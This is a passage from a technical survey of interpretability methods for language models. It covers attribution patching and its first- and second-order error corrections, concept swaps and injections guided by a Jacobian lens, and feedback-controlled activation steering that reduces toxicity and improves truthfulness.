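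Nettasinghe and Joseph found that larger models were easier to predict with a linear map, while Janiak and colleagues found that larger models had steeper jumps. These findings can both be true if small injections stay on a plateau where the slope is steady, and the jumps happen only with larger injections. Neither experiment tests this directly. Testing it would require increasing the dose from 0.1 until the output jumps, within one family of models.

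The dose at which linear prediction stops working also depends on the direction of the perturbation. The similar prompts gave nearly straight curves even for a full swap. The distance to the nearest boundary probably matters more than the length of the perturbation, and a Jacobian at the starting point gives little indication of where that boundary is.

Accuracy also depends on what is being predicted. Ranking the layers of GPT-2 Large by their effect on one score is much easier than predicting a whole activation. When Ameisen and colleagues compared predicted and measured changes in whole activations, they found sizeable errors after just one layer, though they used frozen nonlinearities instead of true derivatives.

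### Averaged Jacobians on new text

A direct test of an averaged Jacobian would compute the matrix from one set of texts, perturb activations in another set, and compare each measured change with the prediction. Much of the 2026 work on the Jacobian lens uses other tests. Yan and colleagues measured how well the averaged matrix reproduces final activations in Qwen3-8B. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* uses held-out text, but it multiplies directions by the Jacobians of that text instead of running the model with a perturbation. This measures how consistent the derivatives are across texts, but leaves out any error from curvature.

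Good behaviour on ordinary text can't replace an intervention test. Mackey and colleagues trained a small update to a model's weights that erased chosen concepts from the lens readout without changing the model's outputs. Two models can therefore produce the same text but have different averaged Jacobians, and so respond differently to interventions.

Nettasinghe and Joseph came closest to the direct test with their predicted gains. They multiplied Jacobians within each prompt, averaged the results, and compared that average with the average measured change on held-out prompts. Because they compared averages, the agreement doesn't show how accurate the prediction is on any single prompt.

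## Estimating the effect of replacing an activation

Attribution patching is the longest-running practical test of first-order prediction. It estimates how a model's output would change if a researcher replaced one activation with the activation from another prompt. Researchers can measure the true effect by making the replacement and finishing the forward pass, so they have been able to check the estimates for many components, tasks and models.

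### Real patches and estimated ones

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail and stores the activations. The researcher then reruns the model on one prompt, replacing a single activation with the corresponding one from the other prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

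A common test uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher summarises the output as one number $M$, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If replacing an attention head's output changes $M$ a lot, that head helps to determine the name. The result depends on the choice of $M$ and the second prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found little consensus on either.

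Every replacement requires its own forward pass. Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt, one for each neuron at each position (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

In 2023, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects at once:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla M(a).$$

Here $a$ is the activation on the prompt being rerun and $a'$ is its replacement. The perturbation is $\delta = a' - a$, and the gradient is a Jacobian with a single row, because $M$ is a single number. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation 30,000-fold for all the attention heads of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt.

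Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for attention head outputs, for queries, keys and values, and for most whole-layer outputs, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. Also in 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections between components. Removing the connections with the smallest estimated effects identified circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a task, better than existing automated methods did. This supports using the estimates to choose which connections to keep, but it doesn't show that the estimated effect sizes are accurate.

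### One saturated unit

Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and $z$ is the first token's score minus the second's. The weight on the first token is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let the output be $M = 10\,\sigma(z) + x$, where $x$ comes from another component. On the original prompt, $z = 6$ and $x = 1$. On the other prompt, $z = -2$ and $x = 0.5$.

| Replacement | First-order estimate | Real effect |
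|---|---|---|
| $z$ from 6 to −2 | −0.20 | −8.78 |
| $x$ from 1 to 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The head's real effect is almost 18 times the other component's, but its estimated effect is smaller. At $z = 6$ the attention weight is close to its maximum of 1 and the slope of $\sigma$ is only 0.0025.

The estimate is much more accurate for a patch in the opposite direction, from −2 to 6. The slope at −2 is 0.105, so the estimated rise is 8.40, and the real one is 8.78. This is partly luck. The slope rises to 0.25 at $z = 0$, returns to 0.105 at $z = 2$, halfway through the swap, and then falls almost to zero. The estimate is therefore too low for the first half of the swap and too high for the second, and the two errors nearly cancel.

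Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B. Many of the activations that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed an attention weight. Their repair recomputes the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example, the attention weight falls by 0.878 and $M$ changes by 10 per unit of weight, so the repaired estimate is −8.78, which is exact. Repairing the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In a real model the estimate still has some error, because everything after the attention weights remains linearised.

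### Paths that cancel

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is 5 and its indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $5 - 4.95 = 0.05$, a tenth of the true value.

GradDrop, the second repair of Kramár and colleagues, makes one estimate per layer, with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. It then sums the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 24 layers and a single layer carries the whole indirect effect. The estimate is 5 with that layer dropped, 0 with the component's own layer dropped, and 0.05 with any one of the other 22 dropped. The result is $6.1/23 = 0.27$. This is only about half the true effect, and its sign is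 lost, but the component is now much less likely to be overlooked. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer.

To check that cancellation was the cause, they divided the direct effect by the total effect, a ratio that equals 10 in this example. For the three neurons that GradDrop rescued most clearly, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation, but the third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Because cancellation depends heavily on the pair of prompts, averaging over many pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop.

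The method with both repairs is called AtP\*. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried, including patching in random order and patching groups of components, and AtP\* needed fewer still. They compared only ranks, so they did not test how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones.

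### Large swaps and normalisation

Nanda attributes the poor estimates for the residual stream to the size of the change. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream, but replacing the whole stream can change its direction completely. The first MLP in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, so replacing its output is similar to replacing the token.

Normalisation makes the effect of such swaps especially hard to estimate. Suppose the stream is $(5, 0)$ on the original prompt and $(0, 5)$ on the other, the model divides it by its length to get $n$, and the output is $M = 3n_1 + n_2$. The swap changes $n$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, so $M$ falls from 3 to 1. As an earlier section showed, the derivative of normalisation removes any change along the original activation. An estimate using this derivative therefore has $n_2$ rising by 1 and $n_1$ staying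 at 1, so $M$ rises by 1. The estimate has the wrong sign because it includes the effect of adding the new activation but not that of removing the old one.

Holding the length fixed at 5 predicts the change exactly, because both activations have that length. Nanda recommends treating the normalisation denominator as a constant for this reason. Kramár and colleagues note that activations from two prompts often have similar lengths but different directions. They expected fixing the length to help for the residual stream but left the test to later work.

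Relevance patching (RelP), described earlier, freezes normalisation and parts of the other nonlinearities. It changes only the rules of the backward pass, so it needs no more passes than attribution patching. Its developers, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, compared both methods with real patches on 100 name prompts in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. RelP agreed better with the real effects, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where Nanda had found the ordinary gradient weakest. The comparison doesn't show which of the frozen parts is responsible for the improvement. Baroni and colleagues found no detectable improvement in attribution patching after removing normalisation from GPT-2 small, so RelP's improvement may come from its other rules.

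### Sampling gradients along the way

The exact effect equals the swap multiplied by the average gradient along the path from $a$ to $a'$, so averaging gradients measured at several points on the path can improve the estimate. This method is called integrated gradients. For the saturated head, averaging the gradients at $z = 5$, 3, 1 and −1 gives an estimated effect of −8.90, within 2% of the real one. The method takes more compute because every component has its own path and needs its own backward passes.

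Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion instead:

$$(a'-a)\cdot\nabla M + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $M$. Software can compute $H\delta$ with a second backward pass, without building the whole matrix. For large swaps they divide the path into $K$ steps and apply the formula at each, which reduces the worst-case remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

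They measured the average error on the five components with the largest real effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of real effects. The table shows some of their results. In the factual task, the model has to supply a fact. A dash means that the method was too computationally demanding to run.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second order, 1 step | Second order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
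|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

On the name task, using several steps usually removes most of the error. A single step can increase the error, as in Pythia-410M, where the swaps are too large for one expansion. GIM, a 2025 method that changes how gradients pass through softmax and normalisation, did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, although its main purpose is to rank connections.

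The factual results are harder to explain. Both multi-step methods should approach the real effect as the number of steps grows. In Gemma-2-2B they agree to within 0.1 percentage points, yet both are about 40% off. In Pythia-410M, the error of integrated gradients rose from 17.26% with 10 points to 18.77% with about 40 passes. Too few steps therefore seems an unlikely cause. The gradients may have been computed for a slightly different intervention from the one Zhang and Wang measured, for example with different token positions or numerical precision.

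Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They tried to correct the estimate for each neuron using only the curvature of its own activation function, and the error rose above 750%. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and had almost no correlation with it.

A second-order term that is large relative to the first-order estimate is also a warning that the estimate may be unreliable. For the saturated head, the term is −0.79 and the first-order estimate is −0.20, a ratio of about 4. Adding the term gives −0.98, still far from −8.78, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point and its second derivative there is also tiny. But the ratio is well above 0.3, the threshold Zhang and Wang use to flag unreliable estimates. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of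 those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

Compute is a problem for all these corrections. A second-order step takes two backward passes for each head on each prompt, and ten-point integrated gradients take ten. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Actually patching the same head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, so component-by-component corrections are hard to justify. RelP avoids this problem because one backward pass still covers every component.

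### How the error grows with the size of the patch

Erramilli treats patches, gradients and joint interventions as different ways of measuring the same unknown effects, an approach called mechanistic tomography. To compare interventions of different sizes, it divides each response by the size $\varepsilon$ of the intervention. If $x$ is the true slope along a direction $d$, and $L$ is the largest curvature, the error in the normalised response is at most

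$$\frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\lVert d\rVert^2 + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu.$$

The first term is the nonlinear error. The remainder grows with $\varepsilon^2$, so dividing it by $\varepsilon$ leaves an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. The other terms come from measurement. The term $\tau$ bounds errors in the raw response, such as rounding, which are magnified when divided by a small $\varepsilon$. The term $\nu$ bounds the sampling error that remains after normalisation.

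Take $L = 0.4$, $\lVert d\rVert = 1$, $\tau = 0.001$ and $\nu = 0$. The bound is 0.201 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 0.030 at 0.1 and 0.102 at 0.01. The smallest bound is at

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{L\lVert d\rVert^2}} \approx 0.07.$$

An experimenter can choose this size when measuring a slope, but the second prompt determines it when measuring the effect of a patch. Attribution patching gives the slope as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and the nonlinear term bounds how far this slope can be from the normalised effect of the real swap.

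A few real interventions at the intended size can correct some of this error. In the small synthetic model described earlier, a single multiplier corrected most of the overprediction, and Erramilli needed only eight interventions to fit that multiplier well. With it, the gradient map explained about 95% of the variance at both sizes tested.

### Patching two activations together

Attribution patching estimates the effect of two simultaneous patches by adding their separate estimates, so it misses any interaction between them.

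Ernst and colleagues work through a small case in which one intervention occurs upstream of the other. The network copies its input $x$ into $a_1$, copies $a_1$ into both $a_2$ and $a_3$, and outputs $a_2a_3 = x^2$. Adding $\delta_1$ to $a_1$ and $\delta_2$ to $a_2$ changes the output by

$$2x\delta_1 + \delta_1^2 + x\delta_2 + \delta_1\delta_2.$$

The last term appears only when both interventions are present. With $x = 3$, $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_2 = 2$, the separate effects are 7 and 6, and the joint effect is 15, which is their sum plus the interaction of 2. The first-order estimate is 12 because it omits both the interaction and $\delta_1^2$.

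To fix this, they make one intervention and then recompute the gradient. After adding $\delta_2$, which raises the output by 6, the slope with respect to $a_1$ is $2x + \delta_2 = 8$ instead of 6. The estimate for both interventions becomes $6 + 8 = 14$, which includes the interaction and omits only $\delta_1^2$. Their full method, Distributed Sparse Interventions, repeats this process while choosing which neurons to change and by how much.

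Across 12 tasks in three models, choosing 64 neurons from first-order estimates and changing them with one shared multiplier gave average accuracies of 0.53 to 0.74, depending on the model and type of task. The iterative method gave 0.86 to 0.98. Some of this gain comes from setting each neuron's strength separately, so it doesn't measure interactions alone. Ernst and colleagues also tried ordinary gradients in place of gradients modified with rules like those of RelP. With 64 neurons, the modified gradients gave higher accuracy in only three of six comparisons, so recomputing and adjusting the intervention mattered much more than the choice of gradient.

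Erramilli measured interactions directly in GPT-2 small on a version of the name task where the answer is Bob and the wrong name is Alice. Earlier work had identified a main group of heads that raises Bob's logit, a backup group that does the same when the main group is missing, and a suppressing group that lowers the logits of names other heads have copied. Replacing the main group's outputs with their averages over similar prompts lowered Bob's logit lead over Alice by 0.46. Doing the same to the backup group lowered it by 0.35, and doing it to both groups lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

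The suppressing group interacted even more strongly with the main group. Across eight versions of the prompt, removing the suppressing heads raised Bob's lead by 2.27, and removing the main heads lowered it by 0.30. If these effects added, removing both groups would raise the lead by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. Once the main heads are removed, the suppressing heads have little left to suppress. A model that treated the groups as independent explained 75% of the variance in the effects of new combinations, and adding this one interaction raised this to 89%.

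### Screening before patching

Attribution patching is most useful for deciding which patches to make. Actually patching a top-ranked component takes one forward pass and shows whether the estimate ranked it too high, but an important component wrongly ranked near the bottom will never be tested. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed both of their repairs to reduce the number of important components missed. They recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, the attention repair alone for queries and keys averaged over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons averaged over many pairs. They suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, because the changes are large and there are few components.

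The shortlist needs to contain more components than a researcher hopes to find. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4. It ranked the head 27th when its real effect was the seventh largest, so a shortlist of the top 20 would have left it out.

Kramár and colleagues also check the components outside the shortlist. They patch random subsets of these components and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component the screen missed. The check assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions like those between the name heads could make it unreliable.

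Actually patching some components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that errors on the same prompt often have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of neurons from across the range of estimates and adds the sample's median error to every unpatched estimate. It uses its remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 patches per layer of 14,336 neurons, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

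The sample has to be representative. Using the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead caused the correction to make the results worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on the name task in one of them.

On Gemma-2-9B, both Guided-AP and patching only the neurons with the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction therefore improved the estimated effect sizes much more than it improved the choice of top candidates. For single neurons and heads, the evidence supports ranking candidates with first-order estimates and then measuring the effects of the best ones with real patches. If a conclusion is about several components acting together, the final test has to patch them together.

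## Steering and editing with fixed Jacobians

Attribution patching uses a Jacobian to estimate the effect of a change that someone has already chosen. Steering uses the Jacobian to choose a change that should produce a desired effect. For example, a researcher who wants to raise the score of the word "Rugby" uses the Jacobian to choose a perturbation, then runs the model to see whether the output changes. Edits like this often work, but their success is weaker evidence of the Jacobian's accuracy than it may seem.

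The steepest first-order direction for raising a token's score is $v = J^\top u$, where $u$ is the token's output direction. If every entry of $J$ were ten times too large, $v$ would still point the same way. Researchers usually rescale $v$ or adjust how much of it they add until the edit works, which discards the size that $J$ predicted.

Even the direction doesn't have to be very accurate. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with the true gradient of the score. A direction with a similarity of 0.3 produces 30% of the best possible first-order effect, about 19 times as much as a random direction.

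### Swapping two concepts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, most edits are swaps, which exchange the amounts of two concepts in an activation. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the lens vectors of, say, soccer and rugby, and the activation contains amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ of them, a swap adds the perturbation

$$\delta = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

For example, if $v_s = (1, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation is $5v_s + v_t = (5.6, 0.8)$, the swap turns it into $v_s + 5v_t = (4, 4)$. A swap is therefore ordinary steering along $v_t - v_s$, with a dose that depends on the activation. If the activation contains little of the first concept, the dose is small.

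Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They replaced the item it had chosen with one outside its ten most likely answers. After the swap, the new item was among the five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then tried the same swap with concept vectors built without the lens. To build each vector, they asked the model to talk about the concept, took the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors, which they call its J-space component, and a remainder. When they rescaled all perturbations to the same size, swapping the J-space component succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%.

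Before rescaling, the J-space component held only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance, which made it about a quarter as long as the remainder. With rescaling, the test compares the two components' effects per unit of length, not their contributions to the original concept vector. The lens vectors also had a built-in advantage, since they are the directions with the largest average first-order effect on token scores. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link between the lens and the model's reports is expected.

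Edits to reasoning are more informative because swapping one word should change a different one. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the output to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap ranked the appropriate new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "ant" might have worked only because it contains some of the vector for "6". To check, they compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that later layers used the new animal to compute the number of legs.

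In a larger test with 90 prompts, lens vectors changed the answer in 60% of trials, and the J-space components of independently built vectors did so in 61%. The remainders of those vectors changed it in 28% of trials, but only 6% when Gurnee and colleagues held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values in the later layers. Most of the remainders' effect therefore came from later layers writing the new concept back into the lens directions.

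### One edit in different contexts

Replacing "France" with "China" can change the model's answer to a different capital, language or continent, depending on the question. An averaged Jacobian can't represent this because, for a given perturbation, it predicts the same change in the score of "Beijing" whatever the prompt asks. In the real model, the later layers make the effect depend on the question.

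Gurnee and colleagues ran 192 such swaps, covering countries, months, animals and number words. The new answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures occurred mainly when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. This may be because, in the formula for $\delta$, a small $c_s$ gives a small edit.

The improvement at double strength doesn't show that the response was proportional, because the test records only which answer came first.

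Context matters even more when the researchers inject a concept instead of swapping it. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. Adding the lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message led the model to report lightning, but it did not write the word until it reached the relevant part of its answer.

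The averaged Jacobian can't represent this difference because it combines the position where the model outputs the name of the thought with the many positions where the injection has little effect.

Gurnee and colleagues also varied the strength of the injection for 100 concepts. They plotted the median reciprocal rank, where the most likely token scores 1, the second 0.5 and the hundredth 0.01. This measure curves sharply even if the logits respond linearly, because moving from rank 1,000 to rank 100 adds 0.009, while moving from second to first adds 0.5. For the main comparison, they used the most effective strength for each kind of vector. The J-space components did nearly as well as the lens vectors, while the remainders produced few reports even at strengths several times larger. This comparison is a fair test of whether any strength works, but it doesn't test the predicted size of the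 effect.

The same edit can change the output on some tasks and have no effect on others. When the model was given a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made it identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so finding a concept there doesn't show that changing it will affect the output.

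### The same tests in other models

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) repeated these experiments on three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is a standard transformer with 64 layers. The other two reuse their layers within a single forward pass. Ouro-2.6B runs a stack of 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a four-layer core 16 times.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
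|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped item reaches the top five | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Swapped concept changes the answer to a question | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Injected concept becomes the top report | None | 31% | None |

Qwen's 42% is close to the 40% (76 out of 192) in the original experiment. Huginn's 13% is low partly because the model answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any edit.

In Huginn, the strongest injections pushed the output in the right direction, improving the median rank of the injected word from 40,666 to 16,258. But the effect was too small to bring any of the 97 concepts into the top 100 at any strength. In Qwen, the best injected concept reached only rank 173.

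Wang and Reid also measured how much each averaged matrix stretches vectors on average, on a scale where the identity matrix scores 1. In Ouro, the score was 1.24 one block before the target and between 0.13 and 0.3 more than one loop away. The responses on individual prompts pointed in different directions, so they cancelled in the average.

One test in Qwen used a fixed Jacobian spanning 39 layers to predict an activation for a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country. The predicted activation had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the real one, and across ordinary text, the top token from the predicted activations matched the model's final prediction 2% of the time. But "Italy", which never appeared in the riddle, was recoverable from the predicted activation. A fixed Jacobian can therefore preserve a few concept directions well enough for steering while predicting most of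 the activation badly.

The Ouro experiments also showed that later computation can undo an edit. Swapping concepts in loops 2, 3 and 4 changed 38% of answers, but swapping them in loop 2 alone changed only 21%. When the loop-2 swap failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop and fell back to 44 by the end of loop 4. The original answer returned to first place, apparently because the later loops recomputed it from the text.

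Deleting a single direction gave a similar result. Removing one concept's direction in loop 2 left all 42 correct answers unchanged. Removing the ten lens directions that best reconstructed the activation left only 6 correct, while removing ten random lens directions did little damage. Later loops can evidently repair the loss of one direction but not the loss of those ten. Wang and Reid didn't remove the other nine directions one at a time, so the result doesn't show whether repair fails when too many directions are removed or whether those nine matter more.

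### Reading and editing

An edit along a Jacobian lens direction should work better than the same edit along the token's plain output direction, which the logit lens would use. Otherwise, the Jacobian hasn't helped choose the direction. Even for reading activations, the Jacobian lens isn't always better. In GPT-2 small and medium, the logit lens ranks the model's next token better at almost every layer, at least when the Jacobian lens is computed from 150 texts or fewer.

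*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* makes this comparison for editing in Minerva-7B, an Italian-English model in which the Jacobian lens was only modestly better at reading. The prompts contain a falsehood, such as "London, capital of France". The test used 25 cases where the model went along with the falsehood but the Jacobian lens still found the true answer.

The researchers then removed the false token's direction $\hat v$, scaled to length 1, from the activation at every position in the later layers:

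$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

By an automatic check, removing the Jacobian direction restored the true answer in 13 of the 25 cases, and removing the plain output direction restored it in 12. Two human annotators, who didn't know which direction had been removed in each case, judged that the Jacobian edit corrected 11 answers and made 3 worse. Removing a random direction corrected none.

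In the formula, the edit uses $J$ only for the direction to remove, while the activation determines how much to remove. In the later layers used here, the direction from the identity matrix worked about as well. The paper warns that the lens direction is not "a calibrated causal magnitude", because the calculation ignores the final normalisation.

A direction can be useful for reading a model's activations but useless for editing them. A linear classifier distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at its best layer, but removing its direction restored none of the 25 true answers and changed only three outputs.

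### Directions with the largest predicted response

A researcher can also look for the perturbation that $J$ stretches the most between two layers, instead of starting from a word. This perturbation is the leading right singular vector of $J$, and power iteration finds it without building the whole matrix. The method starts with any vector $v$, replaces it with $J^\top Jv$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats.

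For the toy block used throughout, $J$ at $(1, 2)$ is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix}10&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from $(1, 0)$, one step gives $(0.928, 0.371)$ and the next gives $(0.924, 0.382)$, which is almost exact. The Jacobian stretches this direction by a factor of 3.41.

Reversing the sign of a singular vector gives another equally valid one, and a fixed Jacobian predicts that the two vectors produce opposite responses of the same length. The real responses can differ in length. In the toy block, adding the vector produces a response of length 3.91, while subtracting it produces one of length 2.94. A search for useful steering directions therefore needs to test both signs.

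The largest change in activations may also have little effect on the output, because the final normalisation before the unembedding multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In Gemma 4 31B, some of these weights are about 30 times smaller than others, so a direction can seem to have a large effect when it moves coordinates that the model then shrinks. Measuring the response in logits accounts for these weights, but a large change in the logits of words that the model would never write still has little effect on the text.

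Steering along directions found this way can make a model use an ability it already has. For example, small base models sometimes start working out a sum step by step instead of guessing the answer. The singular value measures sensitivity at the clean activation, so it doesn't show how far the activation can move in that direction before the model's output degrades.

For a larger change, one can take a small step, recompute the Jacobian at the new activation and use it to choose the next direction. In the toy block, a single step of length 1 along the leading direction leaves a remainder of 14% of the response. Taking two steps of length 0.5, with a new Jacobian for the second, reduces the remainder to 7%. This agrees with the path formula given earlier, in which the true response depends on the average Jacobian along the path. However, every step needs new derivatives, so the matrix is no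 longer fixed.

### Steering with feedback

In another approach, Skifstad and colleagues keep the Jacobians fixed but measure the activation at every layer and correct errors as they arise. Their Activation-LQR (A-LQR) adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method for controlling machines. A-LQR works in four steps.

1. Run the model on two sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones. At each layer $k$, subtract the mean activations to get a direction of length 1, $v_k$, and the distance between the means, $\mu_k$. The target for the component along $v_k$ is $\lambda\mu_k$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering.
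2. Compute the Jacobian $A_k$ of each block at the mean activation of the desired set.
3. Work backwards from the last layer to find a gain matrix $K_k$ for each layer. The gains minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared interventions.
4. While the model writes, measure the last token's activation $z_k$ at each layer and add

$$u_k = (\lambda\mu_k - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_kv_k.$$

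The first three steps happen only once. In the last step, the number in brackets is the current shortfall, and $K_kv_k$ is the same vector on every prompt. For a given concept, the Jacobians therefore determine a fixed steering vector for each layer, and the measurement determines how much of it to add.

In a one-dimensional example of the backward calculation, each block passes a deviation on unchanged, and deviations and interventions have equal weight. The gain is 0.5 for the last correction, 0.6 for the one before and about 0.62 for those further back. Earlier corrections are stronger because an uncorrected error adds to the penalty at every later layer.

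### Why an inaccurate Jacobian can be good enough

Suppose a controller with a gain of 0.6 is designed for blocks that multiply the shortfall by 1. The predicted shortfall falls from 10 to 4, 1.6 and then 0.64. If each block actually multiplies the shortfall by 1.3, then with feedback the shortfall after each layer is $1.3 - 0.6 = 0.7$ times the previous one, so it falls to 7, 4.9 and 3.43 and keeps shrinking.

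Without feedback, the controller would apply its planned corrections of 6, 2.4 and 0.96. The shortfall would then be 7, 6.7 and 7.75, and would keep growing. Feedback works here because each new measurement includes the effect of earlier mistakes.

With the same controller, the shortfall would grow at every layer if the blocks multiplied it by more than 1.6. But the controller's Jacobian can be wrong by tens of per cent and the activation will still approach the target, so reaching the target is weak evidence that the Jacobian was accurate.

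Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on the error. Let $\delta z_k$ be the deviation from a reference activation at layer $k$, and let $\hat A_k = A_k - K_k$ describe how a deviation changes after correction. Then

$$\lVert\delta z_k\rVert \le \lVert\hat\Phi_{k,1}\rVert\,\lVert\delta z_1\rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert\hat\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\left(\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert + \frac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2\right),$$

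where $\hat\Phi_{k,j}$ is the product of the matrices $\hat A$ from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$. The term with $L_i$ is the usual bound on a block's remainder. The term $\varepsilon_i$ appears because the reference is a mean over prompts, and running a block on the mean activation doesn't give exactly the mean activation of the next layer. As with the error formula for uncorrected perturbations, each new error passes through all the later matrices. If the controller makes those matrices shrink deviations, old errors fade.

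In Gemma 2 2B, the bound held at every layer in ten test runs. The researchers estimated $L_i$ from the largest remainder in sampled runs, so this result reflects typical behaviour and does not guarantee that the bound will hold for new prompts. When they used a Japanese prompt and a reference taken from computer code, the linearisation error grew and the bound became looser, but the tracking stayed stable.

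The theorem also describes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference. The steering formula above measures only the component along $v_k$, so an activation can reach its target along that direction and still be far from the reference in all the others.

### Results and costs

To test toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 prompts five times and used a classifier to find the share of toxic continuations. They measured side effects with perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts the text better, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To test truthfulness, they asked questions based on common misconceptions and multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Each cell shows the score without steering, then with A-LQR.

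| Model | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity | MMLU, toxicity steering (%) | Truthfulness score (%) | MMLU, truthfulness steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 → 0.18 | 8.95 → 12.26 | 54.5 → 53.6 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.40 → 0.12 | 8.96 → 22.35 | 66.5 → 65.2 | 41.6 → 60.6 | 67.8 → 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 → 0.12 | 6.74 → 8.35 | 66.0 → 67.1 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
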